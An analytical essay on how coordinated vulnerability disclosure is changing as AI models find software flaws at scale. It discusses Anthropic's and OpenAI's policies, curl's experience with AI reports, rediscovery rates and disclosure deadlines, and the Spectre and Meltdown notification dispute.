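Owners who look for flaws in their own code have done better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Businesses used another Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code. Anthropic says they were fast largely because they did not have to go through volunteers and coordinated disclosure. Most of the flaws that AI models find may never need a warning from outside. Organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, compared with 5,500 from Anthropic's own open-source scanning up to October, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Both counts come from Anthropic, which surveyed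 only some of those organisations.

Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), found it strange that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws by June and suspected "something fishy about the data". His main objection was that Anthropic withheld the details. Some of that secrecy is a normal part of CVD. Anthropic has since published details of individual findings as their confidentiality periods ended, so outsiders can check some of them, but they still have to take Anthropic's word for the totals.

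### Rules to protect the recipients

A finder that can send thousands of reports needs more rules than a hobbyist reporting one bug. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a human security researcher generally reviews and confirms each finding before Anthropic reports it. Anthropic clearly labels reports of vulnerabilities discovered by an AI system. If its tools produce a possible patch, Anthropic includes it, marks where it came from, and offers to help the maintainer get it ready for release. If Anthropic and the maintainer disagree about severity, Anthropic normally defers to the maintainer.

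The company also commits to trying to agree on a sustainable pace with a project's maintainers before sending them a large number of findings, except for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. This rule has no real counterpart in older disclosure policies such as Project Zero's, which were written with slow vendors in mind more than overloaded ones.

The policy's wording on human review is hard to reconcile with the 3,225 direct reports unless "generally" allows for many exceptions. Anthropic has since put direct reporting on a more formal basis with OSS Scanner, a free service launched in October 2026 that sends unreviewed reports only to projects that sign up. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company launched the service because it does not have enough people to validate what its models find. Anthropic's *OSS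 Scanner* recommends the service only to projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

Before the launch, penetration testers, who look for weaknesses by attacking systems with permission, checked 97 high- and critical-severity findings from an early version of the scanner. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid. Projects can pause the reports or leave the service, and findings in the reports don't start a disclosure deadline unless Anthropic later validates them.

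OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, uses its own staff for the human check. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), the company validates the security impact of every finding. A security engineer then reviews the report for accuracy and tests whether the flaw can be reproduced. If an engineer found the flaw, a second engineer does the review. The report typically lists the affected versions and explains how to reproduce the flaw, with demonstration code where possible.

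OpenAI generally follows the recipient's own procedure for reporting flaws. It prefers a security email address or a private GitHub report, avoids public bug trackers by default, and has a program manager handle the correspondence. OpenAI's policy does not commit it to including patches or agreeing on a pace with the maintainer, and its statement of principles includes "high scale, low friction". OpenAI may name the AI system that found a flaw but does not commit to labeling every such report. These rules work well enough for a maintainer who receives one well-checked report from OpenAI, but they protect a maintainer who receives fifty less than Anthropic's rules do.

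### What maintainers report

The best-documented recipient of AI-generated vulnerability reports is curl, a free program and library for transferring data that runs on phones, cars and televisions. Its lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, has written about these reports for years, and his opinion of them has changed more than once.

For a long time, AI-written vulnerability reports were mostly worthless. In earlier years more than 15% of the reports to curl described a real vulnerability, but in 2025 fewer than 5% did, according to Security.NL's *Curl ontving als gevolg van AI bijna alleen nog maar fake bugmeldingen*. The worst reports described functions and crashes that did not exist. In January 2026 curl decided to stop paying rewards for reports, after none of the twenty submitted since New Year had identified a vulnerability (ITPro, *A torrent of AI slop submissions*, 2026). In March, maintainers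 of other projects told Axios that AI-written reports without specific details were flooding their inboxes (*AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, 2026).

Stenberg later said in Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* that invented flaws had disappeared from the reports to curl and that "really good" reports had replaced them. According to Elektroniktidningen's *Nödrop*, reports were arriving about once a day, compared with once every 50 hours in 2025, and the share confirmed as vulnerabilities had recovered to 15 or 16%. More than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, reported the same trend to Stenberg.

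By October, curl was at times receiving about ten reports a day, according to *Daniel's week* (Stenberg, 2026). Each report takes hours or even days to assess, and better reports take longer, but maintainers can usually repair a flaw quickly once they have confirmed it. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), a talk to network engineers, adds that the reports rarely contain fixes. Most of the work is therefore deciding whether a bug endangers anyone, which is also the judgment AI models make least reliably.

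On 5 November curl, which had signed up for OSS Scanner, received 45 suspected vulnerabilities in a single email. Anthropic's scanner had rated one medium in severity and the other 44 low. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

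The last finding had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described. Of the 45 findings, 41 (91%) identified something that needed fixing, which is close to the share that the outside firms confirm, but only 11% were vulnerabilities by curl's standard. The maintainers had recently raised that standard, and the scanner had rated none of the 45 as serious, so the result is little evidence about the findings it does rate as serious. It does show that a model can be right about the code in about nine of ten findings while most of the work it creates for maintainers does not make users safer.

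Some of the proposed patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open on 18 November. Stenberg wrote that the curl project might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

Other maintainers are happier. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL, another widely used cryptography project, told Help Net Security that Anthropic's reports, including raw model output, were "as good and sometimes better than what we get from people". He particularly valued reports with a working exploit, which an engineer can verify immediately. The Apache Software Foundation, which supports a large family of open-source projects, is more guarded. Its *Security scanning at Foundation scale* warns that even constructive reports could take up too much of maintainers' time. The foundation decided that if AI-generated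 analysis was going to reach its projects anyway, it should run the analysis with them and on their terms.

### When maintainers cannot keep up

If a finder owes the warning to users, sending a report to an overloaded project does not yet meet that duty, because a report that nobody has time to read does not help users.

Each report also takes time that a maintainer could spend on others. Suppose she can assess one report a day, ten arrive on Monday, and one of them is as serious as the wolfSSL flaw. She can deal with it that day if the sender marks it reliably, but if all ten look equally urgent, she will take five and a half days on average to reach it. Each careless report therefore delays the repair of another flaw. The sender has more staff and computing power, so it is better placed to sort the reports. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, makes a similar point about the whole system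 in *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*. It expects efforts that rely only on finding and disclosing flaws to fail if they ignore the projects' ability to respond.

Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed longer to design patches. But holding a report back leaves the flaw in the code, where anyone with a capable model can find it. Stenberg thinks that if Anthropic had not sent curl its 45 findings, other people would probably have found and reported them. Different finders can now report the same flaw to a project several days running, as Willy Tarreau of HAProxy, a program that distributes network traffic, has also seen. If honest finders keep finding the same flaws, attackers probably do too.

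In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) rejects the suggestion that curl should disregard AI-generated reports, arguing that users stay vulnerable to a real flaw whatever the maintainers think of the technology that found it. He notes that no law obliges the project to fix anything, but its reputation depends on fixing flaws, and some of its maintainers have contracts to supply secure releases.

The reply is convincing for serious flaws and much less so for minor ones. Hardly any users would have suffered if the 36 ordinary bugs in curl had waited until spring. But in May, Anthropic had not yet reported 827 confirmed flaws that it estimated to be of high or critical severity. Until such a flaw is reported, the people who could repair it don't know about it, but an attacker may. It therefore seems right to report serious flaws immediately, even to a busy project, with a short summary and a tested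 patch, and to hold minor ones until the maintainers want them.

Finders can also pay for more capacity. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies to help maintainers assess and fix the flaws. TNW (2026) reported that in August Anthropic set aside a further $35 million in credits for a fund that supports patching and related work. Credits can pay for AI tools, but they help less with the judgement that takes up most of Stenberg's time. He told Elektroniktidningen that curl mainly needs paying customers so it can employ people.

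Secrecy adds to the shortage because only a small, trusted team can work on a private report, and few people have the skills to join it. Since 26 October 2026, curl has therefore asked finders to report flaws of low or medium severity openly on GitHub and only high and critical ones privately. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) hopes that outsiders will help assess the reports and check the fixes, but concedes that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit the minor flaws. More than 90% of recent submissions fell below high severity, so curl has given up private warning for most of the reports it receives.

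## How long a warning can stay private

A finder keeps a flaw private so that the software's owner can repair it before attackers learn of it. This works only while rediscovery is slow, since the next person to find the flaw may be an attacker, and while attackers need time to turn a patch, which shows where the mistake was, into an attack. The common 90-day deadline was based on the assumption that both took a while.

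In November 2026, two of the best-known finders of security flaws, Google's Project Zero and Anthropic, announced shorter deadlines within three days of each other. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* reports that both will cut the time owners get to fix serious flaws from 90 days to 30. Whether that is wise depends largely on how quickly other people find the same flaws, which researchers have measured only roughly.

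### Two estimates from 2017

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study, defines the collision rate as the share of vulnerabilities that somebody else independently discovers and discloses in a given period. It estimates the rate from one group's private collection of exploits for flaws unknown to the public. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, the risk of independent discovery was 5.7% within a year and below 1% within the first 90 days. The average exploit lasted 6.9 years, but The Intercept (2017) reports that about a quarter survived less than 18 months and another quarter a decade or longer.

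If those figures held for every flaw, someone else would find and disclose the flaw during a 90-day private period in only 1 case out of 100.

The second estimate was much higher. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) counted how many recorded flaws in widely used products, including the Chrome browser and the Android phone system, had duplicates. The rate was 12.7% overall, 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android. For those two products, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came in the first month after the original disclosure. At least 6% of the Chrome flaws therefore had a second finder within a month, a higher share than RAND found in a year.

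Those figures come from the October 2017 revision. The July version drew on more than 4,300 flaws and put rediscovery at 15% to 20% within a year, according to Lawfare's summary in *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities*. Herr and Schneier (2017) acknowledged two mistakes in that version in *What You See Is What You Get*.

For Chrome, the first version covered 3,397 records of high or critical severity and treated 468 as having duplicates, often because the developers had merged one record into another. The blog CyberSecPolitics (2017) raised the more basic objection that a merge does not indicate rediscovery. The same person could, for instance, have reported two symptoms of one flaw.

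Some of the gap between the studies comes from what each one counted. RAND studied flaws that a skilled group had chosen to exploit and keep, and it recorded a second discovery only if the flaw became public. The data would miss an intelligence agency that found the same flaw and kept quiet, so RAND's rate probably understates what attackers know. Herr and colleagues studied flaws that people reported to the owners of heavily searched products. Herr and Ablon (2017) also pointed out in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* that the rate can change significantly with the interval examined.

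A flaw newly reported to its owner looks more like the Harvard cases than the RAND ones, so RAND's figure of 5.7% a year was an optimistic basis for a disclosure deadline even before AI models could find flaws.

### Signs of faster rediscovery

More people are now looking for vulnerabilities. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the US standards institute NIST and two universities, found that public vulnerability records credited 10,326 different finders from January to October 2026, up from 3,987 a year earlier. First-time finders received 70% of the credits. Many of these people presumably use similar AI models, which might lead them to the same flaws.

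The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at the network company Cloudflare, reported a flaw that let anyone buy goods from an online shop for nothing. He was the eleventh person to report it in about six weeks, and he wondered how many others had found it and said nothing. But this is one story about an unnamed shop, and many people would look for a flaw that gives away free goods.

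Even more people found the same Windows flaw, which was reported by a member of Project Zero and 14 others. It was left over from an incomplete repair of an earlier flaw, so all fifteen probably knew where to look from the first patch. According to Google's *Expanding Transparency*, the company receives 15 times as many duplicate reports about its own products as it did in 2023. The total number of reports may have grown nearly as fast, however, so the share that are duplicates may have changed little.

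In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten small, inexpensive models could rediscover 95 flaws in eight projects, including curl and OpenSSL. An AI system built by the researchers' employer, AISLE, had already found the flaws. The researchers gave each model the source code and told it which files to examine. A larger model judged the findings without knowing which system had produced them. It accepted a finding only if the code path, cause, conditions for attack and effect all matched those of the original flaw.

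The best of the ten models found 65 of the 95 flaws in four attempts, and all ten together found 85. With twelve attempts divided among them, three cheap models found 70 flaws for $66. The files were chosen in advance, which made the task far easier than an attacker's, who has to search the whole project. The experiment shows that cheap models can find most of these flaws, but not how many weeks would pass before somebody pointed such a model at the right file.

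Different tools also find different flaws. Project Zero's *Fuzzers vs. AI* compares BigSleep, Google's AI bug finder, with Fuzzilli, a fuzzer (a program that feeds software generated inputs and watches for crashes). In six months, BigSleep found 45 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and Fuzzilli found 37, with 25% overlap. Separate experiments put the overlap nearer 60%. Even at 60%, one tool misses many of the flaws the other finds, so the risk of rediscovery is probably greatest among people who use similar tools.

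The clearest failure of a private period came in May 2026. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim had found a flaw called Dirty Frag in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. He agreed on a five-day private period with the Linux distributions, the groups that package the system for users, to prepare patches together. Within hours, third parties had published the same class of flaw, which The Decoder says they discovered independently. No distribution had a patch ready, and Microsoft's security staff confirmed attacks within 24 hours.

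A week earlier, a team called Xint Code had published another serious kernel flaw, Copy Fail, after a one-hour AI scan. Other people may have started searching the kernel after that news, so the risk that someone else would find Kim's flaw was probably much higher than usual. A shorter private period would not have helped him, since the distributions would have had even less time to prepare.

Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero wrote that a flaw reported today puts users at much higher immediate risk than one reported last year. Anthropic said it was seeing more rediscovery as models improved, and that a bug one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. Both see many flaws, so they are well placed to notice a change, but ITPro does not quote a rate from either.

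### A worked example

Suppose other people find a flaw at a constant rate *r* per day. The chance that someone else finds it within *T* days is 1 − e^(−*rT*). At RAND's rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year, *r* is about 0.00016, and the chance of rediscovery within 90 days is about 1.4%.

Nobody has published a comparable rate for 2026. Purely as an illustration, if half of all flaws had a second finder within 42 days, the period in which the eleven reports of Anand's flaw arrived, *r* would be about 0.0165, a hundred times the old rate.

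| Private period | Rediscovery at RAND's rate | Rediscovery at the assumed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.1% | 11% |
| 30 days | 0.5% | 39% |
| 45 days | 0.7% | 52% |
| 60 days | 1.0% | 63% |
| 90 days | 1.4% | 77% |

Users are at risk while attackers know about the flaw and no fix exists. If the owner releases the fix on day *t* and anyone who rediscovers the flaw is an attacker, the expected number of days at risk is *t* − (1 − e^(−*rt*))/*r*, where *r* is the daily rate of rediscovery. Publishing the flaw on the first day would put users at risk until the fix arrives, but it might also hurry the owner. If it halved the time to a fix from 60 days to 30, users would be at risk for 30 days.

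| What happens | Days of attacker knowledge at RAND's rate | At the assumed rate |
|---|---|---|
| Private, fixed on day 60 | 0.3 | 22 |
| Published at once, fixed on day 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Private, fixed on day 30 | 0.1 | 6 |
| Published on day 30, fixed on day 60 | 30 | 36 |

At the old rate of rediscovery, keeping the flaw private results in a hundredth as many days of exposure as publishing it at once. At the assumed rate, keeping it private is still better, but the difference is only 22 days of exposure compared with 30. This advantage would disappear if half of all flaws had a second finder within 26 days. It would also nearly disappear if publication sped up repairs by the factor of almost two and a half that Arora, Krishnan and colleagues estimated, because the owner would then repair a published flaw by around day 24.

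The last two rows show the effect of a 30-day deadline. At the assumed rate, if an owner meets that deadline instead of finishing on day 60, attacker knowledge falls from 22 days to 6. If the owner misses it and still finishes on day 60, attacker knowledge rises to 36 days. The shorter deadline therefore helps on average if about half of owners meet it. At RAND's rate, more than 99% would have to meet it. A 30-day deadline would have been reckless in 2017 but could be sensible now if rediscovery has become as common as the assumed rate implies.

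Two of the model's simplifications make publication look better than it is. The model treats any second finder as an attacker, although all eleven people who reported the shop's flaw acted responsibly. If only a quarter of second finders were attackers and the rest kept quiet, the 22 days would fall to about 7. The model also counts a day when one attacker knows of the flaw the same as a day when everyone does.

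The rediscovery rate is not constant either. RAND found less rediscovery in the first 90 days than a constant rate would predict, while Herr and colleagues found most of it in the first month. Ten people may find an easy flaw within a week, but it may be years before anyone else finds a difficult one, and a finder usually cannot tell which kind she has. The model also stops when the fix is released, although not everyone installs it that day.

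### From patch to attack

Vendors could once safely release a patch some time before the full details, because an expert needed days or weeks to work out an attack from the changed code. With the help of a language model, Anand did it in 30 minutes for a patch to React, a widely used framework for building websites. Lbath and colleagues cite demonstrations against harder targets: Claude Mythos Preview started from public patches and wrote exploits for browser engines within hours, and GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, developed attacks on six releases of Firefox using only what was public when each release came out.

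Users do not install patches at that speed. In one study that Lbath and colleagues cite, silent automatic updates took 27 days to reach half of the vulnerable machines, and manual updates took 41. Another found that organisations had fully dealt with only 26% of the flaws on a government list of those under attack in 2025.

Since 2021, Project Zero had withheld the details of a patched flaw for 30 days while users installed the patch. According to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*, the team now assumes that attackers need no time to exploit a patch, an assumption it calls "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior". It argues that the 30-day delay gave people a false sense of secrecy, because the patch had already revealed where the flaw was.

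Records of actual attacks do not show a matching change. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited. For flaws added within 90 days of their public record, the median delay between the record and the addition was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. In 2026, public exploit code appeared a median of five days after the record, compared with one or two days in earlier years. The security firm Mandiant did find a steep fall in the time attackers take. In 2018 and 2019 the first attack it observed came an average of 63 days after the patch. By 2023 the gap was only 5 days, and Mandiant's estimate for 2025 is −7 days, meaning that attacks began before the patch. But most of that fall came before language models were finding flaws in real software.

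Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations that their data cannot distinguish. Defenders may have handled more findings, and more severe ones, without slowing down, or attackers may not yet be using these systems much, at least in ways the catalogues record. Rediscovery could have increased under either explanation, since a catalogue of known attacks cannot include the ones nobody has noticed. Still, the case for much shorter deadlines currently rests more on model demonstrations and finders' reports than on any measured rise in harm.

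### The deadlines in late 2026

| Finder or coordinator | Time before publication | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | Flaws already under attack; details already public; the owner asks for publication; rarely, hardware |
| Anthropic, for reports from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for critical and high severity; 45 for the rest | 14 more days if a fix is in progress; 7 days in total if attacks have begun; longer for complex repairs |
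| OpenAI, under its June 2025 policy | Open-ended by default | May publish, for example in the public interest |
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Shorter or longer according to the threat |
| Zero Day Initiative | 120 days | |

Under Project Zero's new rule, "Full X", a flaw becomes public after X days, regardless of when it is patched. Under the old rule, described in Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a flaw patched on day 47 became public on day 77, and one patched on day 83 became public on day 113. Both would now become public on day 90. Until February, users therefore have longer than before to install an early patch (43 days instead of 30 in the first example) but less time to install a late one (7 days instead of 30 in the second).

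Project Zero tried nearly the same rule in 2020 and saw no significant change in how quickly owners patched. The shorter periods to come will be a better test of whether owners patch faster. The team also dropped the 14-day grace period, partly because it now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year. It had spent too much time arguing with each owner over whether a flaw counted as fixed.

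Anthropic's rules allow more discussion. Its deadline was 90 days for every flaw, which still applies to reports sent before January 2027. Under the new policy, the company generally waits 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, down from 45. If an owner patches a high-severity flaw on day 20, Anthropic would normally publish the full details around day 50, whereas Project Zero, under its 2028 rule, would do so on day 30.

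If a maintainer does not answer within 15 days, Anthropic aims to report the flaw to an outside coordinator and then publish on schedule. It also promises to work out a separate timetable for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure software, and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the deadlines don't apply to findings that no human has reviewed, including those from OSS Scanner.

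When Anthropic announced the change, it gave maintainers another 30 days to fix serious flaws that had already passed the old 90-day deadline. The extension was considerate, but it may also lead maintainers to expect that deadlines can move, and a deadline speeds up repairs only if maintainers believe it will hold.

OpenAI made a similar forecast but chose the opposite policy. In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), it expects AI systems to find more bugs of increasing complexity, and concludes that finders and owners may need more time to work on them together. It therefore left its disclosure timeline open-ended, an approach it calls "intentionally developer-friendly". OpenAI published this 17 months before the other two announcements, when there was less reason to worry about rediscovery. At the rate assumed in the worked example, if an owner took 120 days to repair a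 flaw, attackers would know about it for an expected 68 of those days.

Google is more lenient with reports about its own products than Project Zero now is with reports about anyone's. From December 2026, Google will automatically publish reports that earn $10,000 or more, at least 30 days after the repair. It can fix many of its online services without waiting for users to install anything, so it arguably needs those 30 days less than most product owners do.

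### Whether severity should set the date

Anthropic gives owners less time to fix serious flaws. Project Zero does not, arguing that severity affects how much a flaw can hurt users but not how likely attackers are to find it. This argument holds in the worked example, where the formula for days of attacker knowledge does not include severity. If a flaw is twice as harmful, each of those days does twice as much harm, whether attackers rediscovered the flaw or learned of it from publication.

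But hurrying also has a downside, which does not grow with severity. In the earlier invented example of Arora, Telang and Xu's model, society's total loss from a patch on day *t* was 1,600/*t* + *t* units, and day 40 was best. If the flaw did four times as much damage, the total would be 1,600/*t* + 4*t*, which is lowest on day 20. A maintainer with ten reports and one free evening should work on the worst of them first, and she can tell which that is if more severe flaws have shorter deadlines.

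Owners do not reliably make that choice unprompted. The Intercept reports that RAND found that severe flaws were no more likely to be fixed quickly than minor ones. However, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues found that vendors responded faster to severe flaws.

Severity is hard to judge in practice, and outside firms often disagreed with Claude's "critical" ratings. Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer, so a maintainer who gets a flaw's rating lowered from high to medium gains 15 days. Project Zero avoids disputes over ratings by setting the same deadline for every flaw. This has little downside because it reports only flaws with substantial severity and a demonstrated effect on security. Anthropic also reports minor flaws, and a 30-day deadline for every flaw would put needless pressure on volunteers.

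### Can owners work that fast?

The security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that maintainers facing Project Zero's new deadlines "are just going to burn out and give up". Vendors had raised similar concerns with the team before it set the schedule. They feared that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers while vendors were still improving their repair process. They also said that a harsh deadline could make them fix Project Zero's reports ahead of worse flaws from other finders, and that a vendor with no hope of meeting the deadline might stop trying.

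Project Zero responded to the first complaint by spreading the change over more than a year. Silvanovich answered Hutchins by saying that volunteer-run projects had fixed every flaw the team reported to them in 2026 in less than 30 days, except for one that took 31. Ivan Milenkovic of the security company Qualys thought the vendors' point about worse flaws was fair, but told Infosecurity Magazine that "the alternative was letting attackers set the deadline".

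Silvanovich's figure is good evidence about Project Zero's reports, which have to meet the team's standards for clarity and reproducibility, but poor evidence about reports in general. In the programmes that Lbath and colleagues compared, outside maintainers had fixed 58% to 94% of carefully selected reports but only 5% to 26% of those sent in bulk. The lowest figure was for reports that Anthropic sent directly, without review by an outside firm. The programmes also differ in other ways, such as the age of the reports, so the way finders send them does not explain the whole gap.

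Commercial vendors are usually slower than 30 days as well. The Zero Day Initiative passes flaws from outside researchers to vendors, and its median time from report to fix has been between 96 and 119 days every year since 2016. It gives vendors 120 days, so some may be using the time they have, and a shorter deadline might speed them up. The latest figure, from six weeks in which only 28 flaws were fixed, was 148 days, which could be an early sign that vendors are falling behind. Chrome's developers took a median of 36 to 45 days on outside reports in 2026, and 16 to 26 days on those that named an AI system as the finder.

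A well-staffed owner with a clear report can probably come close to meeting a 30-day deadline. A volunteer with one good report often can too, but not with forty, and publishing the reports she hasn't reached would expose her users without making her work faster. The vendors' second complaint is harder to answer than the first, because each finder sets its own date and can't see all the reports waiting for the owner. Anthropic's commitment to agree on a pace before sending many reports therefore matters as much as the length of its 30-day deadline.

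Vendors can sometimes protect users before a patch is ready. Project Zero wants every vendor to plan for when a serious flaw is about to become public, and some vendors have begun to temporarily switch off the affected part of a program. A vendor that can do this remotely within a day can spend a month on the repair with much less risk to its users.

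## Who else should be told before publication

A private report to the owner leaves most of the people at risk uninformed. A phone maker may have built a flawed chip into its phones, a cloud company may run thousands of customers' programs on the same chip, and a government may depend on both. None of them can repair the chip, but with an early warning they could test a patch, switch off a feature or prepare accurate advice. The finder owes the warning to the users, so each of these parties should be told before publication if telling it would protect users more than the added risk of a leak would endanger them.

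### Spectre and Meltdown

The best-documented dispute over such claims concerns Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of most modern processors. To avoid sitting idle, these processors predict which instructions a program will need next and run them early. This leaves traces in the cache, a small area of fast memory, from which an attacker can infer passwords, encryption keys and other data that the processor should have kept separate. Art Manion told the US Senate on behalf of CERT/CC that customers who share machines in a cloud were at particular risk, and that completely fixing most of the flaws required new hardware (*Written Testimony of Art Manion*, 2018).

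Project Zero reported the Meltdown and Spectre flaws to the chipmakers Intel, AMD and Arm in June 2017. It extended its 90-day deadline twice, first to 3 January 2018 and then to 9 January, according to Nellis (2018) in *Intel didn't tell US govt about Meltdown, Spectre until they went public*. Before that deadline, outside experts worked out that operating system developers were preparing patches for what looked like a critical processor flaw, as SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers* explains. The Register, a technology news site, wrote about it on 2 January, and the companies disclosed the flaws the next day.

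By then, some exposed parties had known for months, while others knew nothing. The table draws on Nellis, Fox Business' *Intel warned Chinese companies of chip flaw before U.S. Government*, and eWeek (2018), which covered a talk by Linux developer Greg Kroah-Hartman.

| Party | When it heard | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Google, Amazon | Before publication | Said soon after the leak that they had largely protected their cloud customers |
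| Lenovo, Alibaba | Before publication | Lenovo had advice ready for customers on 3 January |
| Some antivirus makers | Several weeks before publication, from Microsoft | Had time to avoid clashes with the Windows patch |
| Linux kernel developers | Rumours in late October | Could not work together until the last week of December |
| Debian, which packages a widely used version of Linux | No early notice | Its users had no fix ready |
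| Joyent, DigitalOcean, Rackspace (smaller cloud companies) | No early notice | Still working on or testing fixes weeks later |
| US Department of Homeland Security | News reports on 3 January | Its first public guidance was poor |

Some of the people Intel left out could have helped with the repair. Operating systems needed changes as well as the chips, so Linux developers had to write part of the fix. Intel told three companies that package Linux but did not let them talk to each other, and each developed a different fix. In his slides, *Spectre, Meltdown, Forshadow, and Linux*, Kroah-Hartman (2018) wrote, "Companies were notified, but not developers," and blamed the late notice for delayed fixes. He said most of the world runs Debian or its own version of the Linux kernel, so a list of corporate customers was a poor guide to who could protect users.

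The smaller cloud companies could not repair the chips either, but they had customers to protect and competitors who were already ahead. Joyent's chief technology officer, Bryan Cantrill, complained to the Wall Street Journal that others had "a six-month head start". The Department of Homeland Security could have used the time to prepare its advice. Its emergency team, which normally tells the public what to do about serious flaws, first linked to an advisory that said only replacing the chip would fully remove these ones. That was close to the truth but did not help people who had to keep their servers running, and the team later advised installing patches instead.

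Intel gave two reasons for not telling the US government about the flaws. A spokesman said the company had planned to, but the news came out too early. In a letter to Congress, Intel said it had seen no sign that attackers were using the flaws. These reasons are consistent only if Intel saw no urgency and had put off telling the government until the last week before publication. An absence of attacks is a good reason to delay telling the public, but it doesn't explain why an agency that must advise the public should wait too. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had left the decision about whether to tell the government to the chipmakers, as it normally does.

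At a Senate hearing that July, the committee's chairman said only IBM had reported contacting the government before publication. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Slam Private Sector for Meltdown and Spectre Secrecy* (2018) adds that Arm's witness claimed her company had also contacted the government, after telling the manufacturers that use its designs. The senators were especially annoyed that the Chinese company Huawei had learned of the flaws before publication.

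Manion was less critical. He called the process "reasonably successful" because the largest vendors cooperated and protected many users at once, but he thought they had gone too far in trying to prevent a leak. Some early patches were faulty. One for Windows 7 let any user read the protected memory and take over the computer, and another stopped some machines with AMD chips from starting. Manion blamed the faults on the complexity of the problem and, in some cases, a lack of preparation time, so more notice might have prevented some of them, but probably not all.

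Intel did better with Foreshadow, a related flaw that became public in August 2018. Gleixner (2018), in *Handling of embargoed security issues*, wrote that the company told the kernel developers "halfways early" and let everyone involved talk to each other. The developers have since written down what they expect in the Linux kernel documentation. *Embargoed hardware issues* asks whoever reports a hardware flaw for a list of everyone else who knows or should know, so that engineers at different companies can work together. In this role, developers pledge to keep the secret instead of signing confidentiality agreements, and anyone who breaks the pledge loses access to that case and to future ones.

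### What an extra recipient costs

Dave Aitel of Immunity defended Intel's short list, arguing that a company in its position will "tell as few people as possible" to contain leaks. The risk depends on how many people know the secret and for how long. Suppose each organisation has a 1 in 20,000 chance of leaking a flaw on any given day. If *N* is the number of organisations multiplied by the number of days each one knows, the chance of a leak is 1 − e^(−*N*/20,000). The leak rate is invented, but the comparison between the rows holds for any low rate.

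| Who knows | *N* | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 10 companies for 180 days | 1,800 | 9% |
| The same 10, plus 100 operators for the last 7 days | 2,500 | 12% |
| All 110 for 180 days | 19,800 | 63% |

Giving a hundred operators a week's notice raises the risk of a leak by only about three percentage points, while giving them six months makes a leak more likely than not. Manion similarly told the Senate, from experience, that a case with more participants needs a shorter private period. He would first tell the makers of the flawed component, then the companies that build it into their products. He would give major service providers and operators of critical infrastructure advance notice only in rare, severe cases. A vendor whose own policy is to publish quickly may not be told until shortly before publication, even if it could help with the repair.

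His record suggests that the invented rate is too high for ordinary cases. In 30 years and tens of thousands of cases, he knew of only a few leaks by organisations that CERT/CC had told privately, and none by the US government's response teams. But he could count only the leaks he heard about, and an intelligence service that learned of a flaw would keep quiet. He also thought a case as big as Meltdown was unlikely to stay secret through a long private period, and public hints had begun to appear in November 2017.

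An early leak can make short notice worthless. Microsoft ran a programme that told qualified governments about flaws five days before publication. Meltdown was due to be published on 9 January, so they would have heard about it on 4 January, a day after it became public. A week is also too little for some operators. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* (2018), the chairmen of two congressional committees warned that late notice raises the risk for companies that must test patches extensively before applying them. A power station, for instance, has to test an update before installing it, so it might get a month's notice, while a company that only has to restart its servers gets a few days'.

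### Governments and the law

A government that is told about a flaw can warn hospitals and power companies that a chipmaker has never heard of, but it can also use the flaw to spy. Jake Williams, a former US National Security Agency employee, told the Wall Street Journal it was a "near certainty" that Beijing knew what Intel had told its Chinese partners, because the authorities there monitor such communications. Researchers found no evidence of misuse, and Alibaba called the suggestion that it had passed on information "speculative and baseless". The United States has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw its agencies know of or keep it for their own use, so a cautious finder could have the same worry about Washington.

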